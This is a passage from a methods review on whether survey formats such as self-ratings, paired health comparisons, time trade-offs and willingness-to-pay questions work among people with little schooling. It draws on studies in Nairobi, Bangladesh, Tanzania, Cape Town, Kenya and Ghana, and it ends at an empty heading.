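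Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, is another possible explanation. Participants rated their willingness to return a favour at 8.9 out of 10 on average, which leaves little room to tell people apart. They were also more likely to take money from someone outside their home area than from someone within it (38% against 23%), but rated themselves slightly less willing to harm outsiders, which suggests they were reluctant to admit hostility. Flattering answers would remove the correlation between ratings and behaviour only if people exaggerated by very different amounts or crowded together at the top of the scale. If everyone added two points to an honest rating, their order would stay the same. Risk ratings were well spread out, so crowding cannot explain why they failed to predict behaviour.

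Language could matter because words such as "willing" and "risk" may have no exact equivalent in another language. Bauer and colleagues started from Gallup's Swahili version and adjusted some of the wording after piloting. A generally poor translation would have made the hypothetical choices worse predictors too. The translation may still have worked for sums of money but failed for general attitudes, and they had no second language group to test this.

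Bauer and colleagues divided the sample at the median number of years of schooling and found that self-ratings predicted behaviour no better in the upper half. This counts against lack of schooling as the main explanation, but the test was coarse. Each half had about 60 people, so a correlation could be off by 0.25 in either direction. Too few participants had been to college or university to analyse separately, so even the upper half had much less education than the students in Bonn. Self-ratings may only predict behaviour among people with more schooling than most people in Kibera have had.

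The researchers had also simplified some experiments for Nairobi. In Bonn, the test of whether students returned favours was a game that required multiplication. In Nairobi, participants decided how much money to give a previous visitor who had left them a bag of sugar. The wait in the time task was 12 months in Bonn but three in Nairobi, because nearly everyone in a pilot with the longer delay had chosen the most impatient option. These changes make the comparison less exact for favours and patience, but the tasks for risk and altruism stayed very similar, and the self-ratings failed on those too.

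### Was the sample too small?

With 123 participants, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.25, so it could have missed a weak relationship. But the confidence interval for risk ends at 0.16, far below the 0.35 found in Bonn, and none of the intervals for self-ratings in the table includes the corresponding Bonn value. The closest result came from a second measure of returning favours, how much more participants gave to someone who had left them a gift than to someone who had not. It correlated with the self-rating at 0.14, and the interval ends at 0.31, just above the 0.30 found in Bonn.

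However, 0.35 is too high a benchmark for risk, because the Bonn researchers averaged two price lists, which reduces noise, while participants in Nairobi completed only one. Falk and colleagues found that the self-rating's correlation with a single risk experiment in Bonn was 0.24, and an earlier study by Dohmen and colleagues found 0.25 in a representative sample of German adults. The gap to explain is therefore the one between −0.02 and about 0.24, which is still too large to attribute comfortably to chance but smaller than in the usual comparison.

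Some decline was also likely in any new sample, because the researchers had picked the questions that happened to work best for those 409 students. When they tried the original two-question risk measure on 80 other students, its correlation with behaviour fell from 0.41 to 0.29. The risk staircase's correlation fell less between Bonn and Nairobi, from 0.34 to 0.25, so that drop is not evidence that hypothetical choices about risk work worse in Kibera than in Bonn.

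In Nairobi, the contrast between the two formats is clear for patience and altruism but less certain for risk. If the staircase and the self-rating are uncorrelated, a gap as large as the one for risk (0.25 versus −0.02) would appear by chance about 3% of the time.

### Evidence from other countries

Self-ratings of risk have worked in at least one other rural population in a poorer country. Hardeweg, Menkhoff and Waibel compared them with incentivised choices among about 900 people in rural northern Thailand and found a statistically significant relationship. This counts against the idea that self-ratings fail wherever people are poor or live far from a university. But in a sample of 900, even a correlation of 0.07 would be significant, so significance alone doesn't show that the question was useful. The Nairobi interval includes values up to 0.16, so both results could reflect the same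 weak relationship.

Vieider and colleagues (2015) collected self-ratings and incentivised choices in 30 countries, and other researchers have drawn different conclusions from the results. Falk and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the self-rating is valid across cultures. Bauer and colleagues point out that the correlation was positive in most cases but varied a good deal in size and significance, which suggests that validity depends on the setting. Both descriptions can be true. The participants were students, so a lack of schooling in some countries' samples cannot explain the variation. The variation suggests that language or culture matters even among educated people, although samples from 30 countries would also differ somewhat by chance. In a separate study of 121 students in Beijing, about as many people as in the Nairobi sample, Ding, Hartog and Sun found that self-ratings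 did predict choices.

Together these studies make a simple rule about rich and poor countries unlikely. They concern only risk, so they don't show whether self-rated patience or altruism would predict behaviour in rural Thailand. Kosfeld (2022) used the survey's questions about social preferences in Tehran, but not those about patience or risk. Bauer and colleagues call for a series of comparable validations in different places. To separate the explanations, the series would need to include people with different amounts of schooling who speak the same language, and people with similar schooling who speak different languages.

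A study comparing the two measures would also need to look at behaviour outside the laboratory. Falk and colleagues argue that a hypothetical choice about money is tied to financial decisions, while a general self-rating may predict a wider range of behaviour. In Germany, people who rate themselves as more willing to take risks are more likely to be self-employed and to smoke. In the global data, a risk score combining the two measures also predicts both behaviours, and Falk and colleagues describe the relationships as similar in nearly all countries. However, the combined score cannot show which measure is responsible. A Kibera resident who rates herself at 9 may turn down a researcher's draw but still take the risk of opening a shop. The Nairobi study did not test whether self-ratings predict decisions like that, so its results show only that her rating is a poor guide to what she will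 do in an experiment.

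## Do paired comparisons give the same results at different levels of schooling?

In a paired comparison, people judge which of two items is better. They don't have to rate themselves with numbers or make hypothetical choices involving sums of money, so the method should suit people who have trouble with scales. Researchers then turn thousands of these judgements into a numerical scale.

### From choices to a scale

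The usual method follows the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it. People choose whichever item makes the better impression at that moment. If two items are far apart, nearly everyone picks the better one, and if they are close, the choices split almost evenly. The share of people who choose A over B therefore indicates how far apart A and B are. When the variation in impressions follows a bell curve, the relationship is

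*P*(A over B) = Φ(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the scale values of the two items, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the distance between them into a probability. This is the probit model. The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different curve, the logit form:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

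AI developers often use this second form in reward models, which predict which output people would prefer.

Suppose 80% of respondents say that a person with condition A is healthier than a person with condition B, and 80% say the same of B compared with C. In the probit model, the distance from A to B and from B to C is 0.84, because Φ(0.84) is 0.80. A and C are then 1.68 apart, so about 95% of people should choose A over C, even if nobody has compared them directly. In the Bradley–Terry model, each distance is the logarithm of the odds, ln(80/20) or 1.39, and the prediction for A and C is 94%. With a hundred conditions, no set of values fits all the answers exactly, so a computer finds the values that fit best.

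The scale's unit is the amount of variation in people's judgements. Two conditions will therefore appear further apart among people who judge them consistently than among people who don't, even if both groups see the same difference between them. The model also treats uncertainty within a person the same as disagreement between people. If 80% of choices favour A, everyone might lean towards A, or four-fifths of people might be certain of A and the rest certain of B.

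### "Who is healthier?" in five countries

Researchers need a scale of this kind for the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. They give every health problem a disability weight from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (a loss equivalent to death) and multiply that weight by the number of people living with the problem. In the 2010 edition, blindness has a weight of 0.195, so five people who live with it for a year together lose about as much health as one person loses by dying a year early.

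A small group of health professionals supplied the judgements for the 1996 edition, and research in Zimbabwe gave a reason to doubt that their views matched everyone else's. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) reports that Zimbabwean health professionals' ranking of 22 conditions had a correlation of 0.91 with the 1996 weights, but only 0.34 with the Zimbabwean public's ranking.

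*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) therefore asked the public, using paired comparisons so that people with little or no schooling could understand the questions. Respondents considered two imaginary people with different health problems and said which one was healthier. The descriptions used everyday words and usually left out the cause. For example, the version that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) later translated for *Disability weight measurement for the severity of different diseases in Wuhan, China* describes metastatic cancer as "has severe pain, extreme fatigue, weight loss and high anxiety".

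The household surveys reached 13,902 adults. Interviewers visited randomly selected homes in a rural part of Bangladesh, three provinces of Indonesia, Lima in Peru and the Tanzanian island of Pemba, and telephoned people in the United States. Each respondent compared 15 pairs drawn at random from 108 conditions. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries volunteered for a web survey that covered all 220 conditions in the study. The team recruited many of them through scientific journals, conferences and institutions involved in the project.

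Salomon and his co-authors estimated a separate scale for each survey and correlated it with the scale from all the answers combined. The table shows these correlations alongside respondents' schooling.

| Survey | No schooling | Primary only | Higher education | Correlation with pooled scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 43% | 32% | 4% | 0.75 |
| Tanzania | 35% | 26% | 1% | 0.9 or more |
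| Indonesia | 7% | 40% | 35% | 0.9 or more |
| Peru | 1% | 10% | 41% | 0.9 or more |
| United States | under 1% | 2% | 62% | 0.9 or more |
| Web | under 1% | under 1% | 93% | 0.9 or more |

They also compared the web survey directly with the Tanzanian survey and found a correlation of 0.89. From these results, they concluded that researchers can use the format in virtually any population and that judgements about health vary much less between cultures than critics had assumed.

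IHME, the Seattle institute that coordinates the project, went further in its summary and reported that education seemed to have little effect on the results. It based this on the comparison between the web survey and Tanzania, whose sample it describes as having the lowest average education. Tanzania did have the fewest people with higher education, but Bangladesh had the most people with no education and the lowest correlation.

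That doesn't prove schooling was responsible. In Tanzania 61% of respondents had at most primary education, not far below the 75% in Bangladesh, but their answers were much closer to everyone else's. The two places also differ in language, religion, diseases and much else.

The correlations in the table are also somewhat inflated, because each survey contributed to the pooled scale. The Bangladeshi answers made up at least a tenth of the pooled data, so the scale from Bangladesh was partly correlated with itself. The correlation of 0.89 between the web and Tanzania surveys doesn't have this problem.

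### What random answers do to the scale

As in the earlier example of the students and the farmers, random answers move every share towards 50% but not past it. If a fraction *g* of respondents pick at random and a share *p* of the others choose A, the observed share is

(1 − *g*)*p* + *g*/2

Suppose 80% of attentive respondents choose condition A over condition B, but 40% of all respondents answer at random. The observed share choosing A is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%. A researcher who doesn't know about the guessing would still rank A above B, but would estimate the probit distance between them as 0.47 instead of the true 0.84.

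| True share choosing A | Observed share when 40% guess | True distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 65% | 59% | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.64 | 0.74 |

When 40% of people guess, large distances shrink proportionally more than small ones. A true distance of 0.39 shrinks to about 59% of its length, and a distance of 1.64 to 45%. The observed share choosing either option cannot exceed 80%, however obvious the comparison is.

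People who consistently misunderstand the question distort the results more than people who guess. Both people in each pair are unwell, so a respondent might easily think the interviewer is asking who is sicker. If 20% of respondents always pick the sicker person, a true share of 80% falls to 68%, the same as when 40% guess. If more than half did so, the order would reverse. This is a realistic concern because, when asked agree-disagree questions in Nepal, people explained their views clearly and then chose the opposite answer.

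Guessing can also reduce a group's influence on a scale that pools its answers with other people's. Suppose two groups of equal size have opposite views: 80% of the first consider A healthier, and 80% of the second consider B healthier. Their combined answers should split evenly. But if 40% of the second group find the task too hard and answer at random, 32% of that group choose A instead of 20%, and A's combined share rises to 56%.

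### Was Bangladesh just noisier?

Salomon and colleagues describe the Bangladeshi answers as the noisiest of the five household surveys. But random answers alone are unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.75, because the sample was large. With 2,610 people answering 15 questions each, every condition came up in about 725 comparisons, so chance would typically change the share it won by only about two percentage points.

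Suppose that, without guessing, the shares would be spread evenly from 20% for the worst condition to 80% for the mildest. If 40% of answers were random, the shares would range from 32% to 68%, but their correlation with the true shares would still be about 0.98. Even if 80% of answers were random, the correlation would be about 0.88. It would fall to 0.75 only if nearly nine in ten answers were random. More likely, Bangladeshi respondents interpreted some of the descriptions differently or disagreed with people elsewhere about how bad certain conditions are, but the overall correlation is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

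The same arithmetic makes the good result from Tanzania less convincing. A correlation of 0.89 with highly educated volunteers means that enough people on Pemba understood the question to produce a similar order of conditions, not that most of them did. This may not matter much if the researchers want to know how severe the public considers each condition, because a large sample can compensate for many careless answers. But the correlation is little help in judging whether a particular person with no schooling could do the task, and a study with 50 such people would be far less reliable.

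### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation also doesn't measure the shrinkage, because it stays the same when every value in one population is multiplied by the same number. Suppose three conditions have scale values of 0, 1 and 2 in one population and 0, 0.5 and 1 in another. The correlation is 1, but when people compare two neighbouring conditions, 84% of the first population pick the healthier person and only 69% of the second do. People in the second population may be guessing more or disagreeing more with one another. Uneven shrinkage, as in the table above, would lower the correlation only a little.

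Salomon's team also calculated Lin's concordance coefficient, which, unlike the ordinary correlation, falls when one set of values is more compressed than the other. It was almost the same as the ordinary correlation in most surveys and slightly lower in Bangladesh, at 0.72. These results would be reassuring if they came from the raw scale values, but the team may have used the normalised values shown in its graphs of the same comparisons. Normalising puts the values on a common scale, which would have removed most of the shrinkage before the team checked for it.

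The choice of conditions also helps produce high correlations. The list ran from mild hearing loss to severe brain damage, so anyone who can tell minor conditions from severe ones will put most of it in roughly the right order. People who agree on that rough order could still disagree sharply about, for example, whether depression is worse than a missing leg.

### The distance from death

Paired comparisons between health problems can show that one is worse than another, but not how either compares with death. To convert the scale into disability weights, Salomon's team also asked trade-off questions about 30 of the conditions, in which respondents compared the benefits of preventing deaths with those of preventing illness. They asked these questions only in the web survey, where 93% of respondents had higher education.

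The researchers then fitted a line relating the pooled scale to the weights from those 30 conditions, and used it to convert the rest. This corrects for even compression of the scale, because the line becomes steeper to compensate. People in Bangladesh and Tanzania therefore helped to decide the order of the conditions and the relative distances between them, but only the web volunteers decided what fraction of a lost life each condition counted as. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether people in different countries would make similar trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal problems.

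Later studies suggest that this step affects the weights a good deal. In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016) added "full health" and "being dead" to the list of conditions, so that respondents could place both on the scale through ordinary paired comparisons. According to Liu and colleagues, the Korean weights ran from 0.084 for mildly impaired distance vision to 0.912 for an untreated spinal injury at the neck. In the 2010 study, the same two conditions had weights of 0.004 and 0.673. The samples and some other details also differed, but a twentyfold difference in the weight for mildly impaired distance vision is hard to attribute to Korean opinion alone.

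In a Chinese example, the studies being compared share more of their respondents. He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can global or national disability weights represent provincial level?*, surveyed 39,446 people in Anhui province, 6,258 of whom also provided the Anhui data for a national study. For mild anaemia and mildly impaired distance vision, the national study's weights for Anhui were about three times as high as those from the provincial survey. He and colleagues had converted their scale with the help of the existing global weights, whereas the national team had asked Chinese respondents trade-off questions. He and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the gap, but they could not test it.

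### Objections to the word "healthier"

Soon after the study appeared, the economist Erik Nord argued in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010* (2013) that its claim of common values clearly overstated international agreement, and that nobody had validated the conversion of simple choices into weights. He also objected that "health" has no clear meaning as a single quantity. In everyday language, only some conditions count as being ill, so asking who is healthier may make physical disabilities seem milder than they are.

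Some of the weights fit this objection. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in the earlier edition to 0.20, and the weight for infertility fell from 0.18 to 0.01. A respondent could reasonably say that a blind woman who never gets ill is healthier than a sighted woman with migraines, without thinking that blindness is the smaller problem. Salomon and colleagues accept that the focus on health may partly explain the fall in the weight for blindness.

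They had chosen that focus deliberately. How much a condition affects people's lives can depend on their work, their income and how others treat them, as critics of the earlier weights had pointed out. *The impact of social and psychological consequences of disease* explains that the 2010 team tried to separate health from wider welfare, partly to reduce the influence of such circumstances. If they succeeded, some of the agreement between countries is due to the choice of question. An office worker and a farmer might both say that a man with a stiff shoulder is healthier than a man with severe back pain, even though only the farmer would lose his livelihood to a stiff shoulder.

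Salomon's team make a similar point about the short descriptions. Leaving out details may have exaggerated agreement by removing things people would have disagreed about, but could also have reduced it if people filled the gaps with details from their own surroundings. Someone reading about an amputation, for example, may picture a modern artificial leg or a pair of home-made crutches.

Salomon and colleagues are more careful on the main dispute than the title of their article suggests. They say that the five countries are not a random sample of the world, that results might have differed elsewhere, and that broad agreement could hide disagreement about particular conditions. They still regard the correlations as strong evidence against the idea that judgements of health vary widely. An earlier study of 14 countries found larger differences, but it relied on only 241 informants, and Salomon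 and colleagues suspect that the way those informants were selected exaggerated the differences between countries.

### Later surveys

Most of the later evidence comes from people with a lot of schooling. Salomon et al. (2015) combined the 2010 answers with new web surveys in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Neethling and colleagues report that the new weights correlated with the old ones at 0.99. But the two sets of weights shared much of their data, and the added respondents all lived in high-income countries.

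National studies tend to find weights that correlate highly with the global ones, but many of the individual weights differ considerably. The Anhui weights correlated with the global ones at 0.87, yet 21.5% of them differed by a factor of two or more. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 37,318 people in Japan and also found a high correlation, but 24.3% of the weights differed by more than a factor of two. Many of these differences are for mild conditions and are tiny in absolute terms, but they still matter when a condition is common. If ten million people have a condition, raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 100,000 lost years of health to each year's total.

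Some of the differences are systematic. Liu and colleagues in Wuhan interviewed 2,610 people at home and surveyed 3,140 online, and their weights correlated with the global ones at 0.88. Weights for conditions involving disfigurement were about 70% higher than in the global set, after allowing for other symptoms. Those for conditions involving substance use were about 57% higher, and those for conditions with mental symptoms about 39% lower. In Anhui, mild cannabis dependence had a weight of 0.405, ten times the global figure. He and colleagues point to differences in drug policy and attitudes. Salomon's team had already suspected that respondents were judging drug users' behaviour as well as their health, because these descriptions, unlike most others, named the cause.

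In Anhui and in a recent Dutch survey, the researchers used a flexible curve to convert their own scale values into weights that matched the global ones as closely as possible, so the resulting weights were bound to cover a similar range. High correlations after this step still give some evidence about the order of conditions, but they don't show whether respondents distinguished between them as sharply as people elsewhere.

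The Dutch survey is one of the few to compare people with different amounts of schooling in the same country. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, divided 3,994 respondents into three education groups and found correlations of 0.95 or more between the groups' scales. These are rank correlations, which use only the order of the conditions, so even severe shrinkage in one group would not have lowered them much. The lowest group included everyone with lower secondary education or less, and all the respondents belonged to an online survey panel. Maertens de Noordhout, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2017), in *Disability weights for infectious diseases in four European countries*, analysed the earlier European surveys by country and by type of respondent. According to Haagsma and Charalampous, answers in those surveys varied more between countries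 than between other groupings.

The Dutch researchers also repeated one pair during the questionnaire. When the two conditions appeared in the same order, 74% of people gave the same answer again, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. If everyone had a firm opinion about the pair and departed from it only by guessing, about 30% of the answers would have to be guesses. Many people were probably just undecided between two similar conditions. Even so, given this result, a guessing rate of 40% is not an extreme assumption for tired or confused respondents.

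### A poor suburb of Cape Town

The most worrying result comes from Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town, where Neethling and his colleagues used the 2010 team's descriptions and software to have 677 people compare 51 conditions. The resulting weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the global ones.

Lack of schooling is not an obvious explanation, because only four respondents had never been to school. About three-quarters had not finished secondary school, but the Tanzanian respondents had much less education and agreed far better with the rest of the world. Language may have played a part, since the interviews were in English and some respondents spoke Afrikaans at home.

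Neethling and colleagues suggest that people in Lavender Hill cared more about physical mobility than about mental functioning, which would make sense because many people there depend on manual work. An untreated broken forearm had a weight of 0.488, compared with 0.043 in the global set, and severe intellectual disability came last. But a preference for mobility doesn't explain why a spinal injury at the neck ranked 30th, below a dislocated shoulder in 21st place, or why ear pain ranked fifth.

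Other results also suggest confusion. Blindness had a slightly lower weight than moderately impaired vision, and moderate dementia a lower weight than mild dementia. Respondents did not clearly distinguish blindness from moderately impaired vision, which should be easy to tell apart, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the study doesn't show that they considered blindness milder. Respondents chose the first person mentioned 53% of the time, too small a bias to cause these results. Neethling and colleagues did not repeat any pairs, so they could not check whether people gave the same answer twice.

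Better-educated samples have produced odd rankings too. In the Netherlands, severe dementia had a lower weight than moderate dementia. In Wuhan, where more than half the respondents were college graduates, terminal illness with medication had a higher weight than terminal illness without it (0.568 versus 0.344). Some of the descriptions are probably unclear to everyone. A researcher who saw such results only in a poor suburb might wrongly blame the respondents.

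Despite these problems, a single set of weights makes countries' figures comparable. For this reason, Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014) preferred one global set in *Review of disability weight studies*, even though they found that different methods gave widely varying weights for similar conditions. The project still uses a single set. Its 2021 estimates for autism applied weights from the 2010 and European surveys in the same way everywhere (*The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*).

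The 2010 data could test the effect of schooling more directly than any comparison between countries. Salomon's team recorded each respondent's education, and their Bangladeshi sample included 1,125 people who had never attended school and 662 with secondary or higher education, all from the same rural subdistrict. Researchers could estimate a separate scale for each group, then compare the order of the conditions and the distances between them. If the unschooled group had the same order but shorter distances, that would point to guessing or disagreement within the group. If particular conditions changed places, the next step would be to examine how those conditions were described.

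## Can people with little schooling answer questions that trade one good against another?

Paired comparisons rank health conditions, but a health ministry with a fixed budget also needs to know how much of one benefit people would give up to get more of another. Salomon's team asked about such trade-offs only in its web survey. Other researchers have asked trade-off questions of people who cannot read, mostly in three formats.

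### Three ways to ask for an exchange rate

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers describe each option by several attributes, which they vary from question to question. *Using discrete choice experiments to inform the design of complex interventions* lists the attributes for an experiment on male circumcision services in Tanzania, including opening hours and a transport voucher. A question using these two might be: "Clinic A opens during normal working hours and gives you a voucher for 4,500 shillings. Clinic B also opens at weekends and gives you a voucher for 500. Which would you use?"

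Someone who picks B values weekend opening at more than 4,000 shillings. To estimate the average exchange rate, researchers can use the same logit curve as for paired comparisons, but they split each option's value into parts:

*P*(B over A) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if only B opens at weekends, *x*<sub>2</sub> is how much larger B's voucher is, in thousands of shillings, and *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> are the weights people give them. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.4, weekend opening is worth 0.8/0.4 = 2 thousand shillings. In the question above, the sum is 0.8 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.8, so 31% of people choose B.

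Random answers shrink both weights by similar proportions, so they change the exchange rate much less than they change the weights. Ignoring an attribute distorts the exchange rate more. If half the respondents looked only at the voucher, the weight for weekend opening would fall by roughly half, and researchers would estimate its value at about 1,000 shillings.

The time trade-off measures how much life people would give up for better health. Researchers often use it with the EQ-5D-5L, a version of the Chinese survey's health questionnaire that grades five aspects of health on five levels of severity. An interviewer might ask, "You could live for ten years in severe pain and unable to walk, or for six years in full health. Which would you prefer?" The interviewer then changes the number of healthy years until the person finds the two lives equally good. If they are equal at six years, the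 condition has a value of 6/10, or 0.6. Full health has a value of 1 and death 0, and conditions that people consider worse than death have negative values.

In the third format, researchers ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death: "A disease will kill 20 in every 1,000 people over the next ten years. A medicine lowers your risk to 15 in 1,000. How much would you pay for it?" If 1,000 people would each pay 400 dollars, together they would spend 400,000 dollars to prevent five deaths. Economists call the resulting figure, 80,000 dollars per death prevented, the value of a statistical life.

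| Format | Reading or listening | Memory | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice experiment | Two options with several attributes each | Up to ten or more details at once | Little, but gains on one attribute must be weighed against losses on another |
| Time trade-off | One condition described in five phrases | The condition, while the number of years keeps changing | Comparing lengths of life |
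| Paying for lower risk | A story about a disease and a treatment | The risk before and after treatment | Comparing small fractions and turning the difference into a sum of money |

### Choice experiments with pictures and spoken questions

Mangham, Hanson and McPake (2009) wrote a guide to discrete choice experiments in low-income countries, *How to do (or not to do)... Designing a discrete choice experiment*. They recommend the method for learning about preferences when researchers have no data on people's actual choices. Researchers in these countries have often used pictures and an interviewer's voice instead of written text.

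In *Heterogeneous HIV Testing Preferences in an Urban Setting in Tanzania*, interviewers read everything aloud in Kiswahili and showed graphics on a tablet. Participants first said which level of each attribute they liked most and least. To test comprehension, the software then had each participant choose between an option that combined all their favourite levels and one that combined all their least favourite. Someone who guessed would fail half the time, but someone who looked at only one attribute would always pass, because the first option was better on every attribute.

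*Designing a package of sexual and reproductive health and HIV outreach services* describes a check of the pictures used in an experiment with young people in Malawi. Thirty-one participants identified images correctly more than 75% of the time, and 97% could tell apart two images showing different levels of the same attribute. The second result matters more because respondents have to notice how the options differ, and because interviewers explained every image before the choices began.

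In *Women’s preferences for antenatal care in Tanzania*, every participant answered all 12 questions, which used simple pictures. That shows the women could get through the task, but they could have guessed. Better evidence comes from an exercise in which women thought aloud while choosing, because their comments showed them weighing one attribute against another.

These checks suggest that people with little schooling can follow illustrated choices, but they do not show whether pictures produce the same exchange rates as text. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people who can read to either pictures or text. With people who cannot read, they would instead need to compare spoken questions with and without pictures.

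### Giving up years of life

The time trade-off takes more stamina. In *Developing the EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Uganda Using the ‘Lite’ Protocol* (Yang, Katumba and colleagues, 2021), each participant completed 20 of these tasks with an interviewer and a tablet. In Kenya, participants did both time trade-offs and choices between two health conditions. Waithaka, Kairu and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences administering the EuroQol five-dimension five-level (EQ-5D-5L)*, interviewed 23 of them afterwards and held 16 debriefing sessions with interviewers and supervisors. Participants generally found the choices easier and quicker than the time trade-offs.

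Participants with less education often needed repeated explanations, but an interviewer in Nyeri observed that people there could be illiterate and still understand well. Interviewers ended the session when someone could not follow the practice tasks, which one supervisor thought had happened about twice. The wording also caused trouble for people who could read. The Kiswahili version used *kidogo* for "slight" and *kiasi* for "moderate", which many people use interchangeably. Some participants heard *huna* ("you do not have") as *una* ("you have"), which turned a description of good health into one of illness.

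Some participants would not give up any years of life because, as one put it, "life belongs to God". In Kakamega, people were reluctant to talk about death because they believed that doing so might bring it about. A few participants ended the interview over such beliefs. Waithaka and colleagues sought out people who had refused to trade, so their interviews show why people refused but not how common refusal was.

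When people refuse to trade away any time because they consider life sacred, their answers make treatment for severe illness look less valuable. Each refusal is scored as a value of 1 for every condition, as if extreme pain were as good as full health. If 80% of people value a severe condition at 0.3 and 20% refuse to trade, the average is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.44. Curing the condition for a year then appears to add 0.56 of a healthy year instead of 0.70.

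Other participants surprised the researchers in the opposite direction. The training used life in a wheelchair as an example of a condition better than death, but some people said they would rather die because they did not want to be a burden or face discrimination. In hilly areas, they could not see how a wheelchair would help. An interviewer in Isiolo, where armed raids occur, reported that people who cannot run get left behind and killed. These reasons make sense, even though the answers could look like a failure to understand the exercise.

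Interviewers responded by stressing that the situations were imaginary, or by switching to an example such as having a fever. They also told people who refused to trade that this was research, not real life. This reassurance helps people who fear that talking about death will cause it, but it could also persuade people with a settled objection to give a number they don't believe in.

Researchers elsewhere changed the materials. Waithaka and colleagues report that a team in Egypt added pictures of the health conditions, read each one aloud twice and used traffic-light colours for severity. Studies in Morocco and Pakistan reportedly also used graphics successfully with people who had limited literacy. Colours make the order of the severity levels obvious, but a red card may make a problem seem worse than words alone. The Egyptian team also replaced the wheelchair with a migraine. Researchers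 in Vietnam asked about a third person because talking directly about death was sensitive.

### Cash or lives in Ghana and Kenya

The research organisation IDinsight asked poor households even harder questions in 2019. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, funded the study because it has to compare programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that give people money. It had mostly relied on its own staff's judgements about how much each was worth.

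*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 1,820 people in two regions of each country. Average consumption was about 750 dollars per person per year after adjusting for local prices. Fifty-six per cent could not read and write, and 43% had not completed any primary school.

The interviewers first explained risk using lotteries, which most people knew, and then dangerous roads and deadly diseases. They illustrated risks on a grid representing 1,000 people, coloured to show who a medicine would save and who it would not. They then asked how much participants would pay to lower their own risk of death by 5 or 10 in 1,000 over ten years. Participants could spread the payments over that period, so their answers depended less on the cash they had at the time. The team had planned to have participants choose from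 a printed card of prices, but this did not work for people who couldn't read, so interviewers accepted any amount.

The second method, described in IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019), asked participants to choose between two programmes for their community. Programme A saves six children under five and gives 1,000 dollars each to five extremely poor families. Programme B saves five children and gives 1,000 dollars each to a larger number of families. Each programme appeared as a picture, and participants made three choices with different numbers of families. If they chose Programme A every time, the interviewer raised the number of families in Programme B to 1,000 and then to 10,000, when the cash would total 10 million dollars.

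| | Kenya | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Can read and write | 68% | 19% |
| Passed all checks on risk | 54% | 72% |
| Value of a statistical life, adjusted for local prices | $88,080 | $71,567 |
| People who passed both checks on cash and lives | 794 | 807 |
| Always chose to save the extra child | 24% | 52% |
| Cash transfers worth as much as one child's life (standard error) | 14.5 (67.2) | 200.9 (1,352.4) |

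The Ghanaians were much less likely to be able to read but did better on the risk questions. Differences in language, interviewers or familiarity with lotteries could explain this, but it is another reason to test comprehension directly rather than infer it from literacy. In a regression on a slightly larger sample, which controlled for consumption and other characteristics, people who could read were willing to pay almost the same as people who could not.

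### Did people understand the risks?

Sixty-three percent of respondents passed all four checks on risk, and the team dropped the rest from the main estimate. For the smaller reduction in risk, this lowered the value of a statistical life from $99,869 in the full sample to $78,577.

Most of the test questions had two possible answers, so a person could guess correctly half the time. For example, 81% correctly said that 10 chances in 1,000 of winning a lottery are better than 5. If everyone who didn't know guessed, only about 62% knew. Another question offered three vaccines that lowered a risk of 50 in 1,000 to 20 in 10,000, 40 in 1,000 or 30 in 1,000. Only 34% chose the first, about the share expected from guessing. Yet even people who ignored the second number in each risk would have got this right, because 20 is the smallest of the first numbers. Perhaps some took "to 40 in 1,000" to mean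 "by 40 in 1,000".

GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports the 34% for a different question, whether 1 in 100 is a larger risk than 2 in 1,000. Redfern and colleagues report that 84% answered that question correctly. One of the accounts must be wrong, and the difference matters because GiveWell cites the 34% as evidence that people could not tell very different risks apart.

The amounts people offered provide another test, because twice the protection should be worth about twice as much when the sums are small compared with a person's income. People who passed the checks offered 393 dollars on average for the smaller reduction and 754 for the larger one, close to double. But they answered both questions in the same interview and may simply have doubled their first answer. Comparing only first answers avoids this problem. People who began with the smaller reduction offered 452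 dollars, and people who began with the larger one offered 668, about one and a half times as much.

GiveWell reports a more serious failure in an earlier pilot, where making a vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay for it. An estimate of the value of a statistical life would therefore be one-fifteenth as large if researchers asked about the more effective vaccine. Redfern and colleagues note that highly literate people also struggle to judge the scale of risks, so the problem is partly a weakness of the method.

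Some participants understood the numbers but based their answers on market prices, saying they would pay less for a child's medicine because children's medicines cost less. When IDinsight asked 675 people to explain why they would pay different amounts for themselves and their child, 72 mentioned market prices. Excluding these 72 people did not change the main conclusions.

### What the refusals do to the estimates

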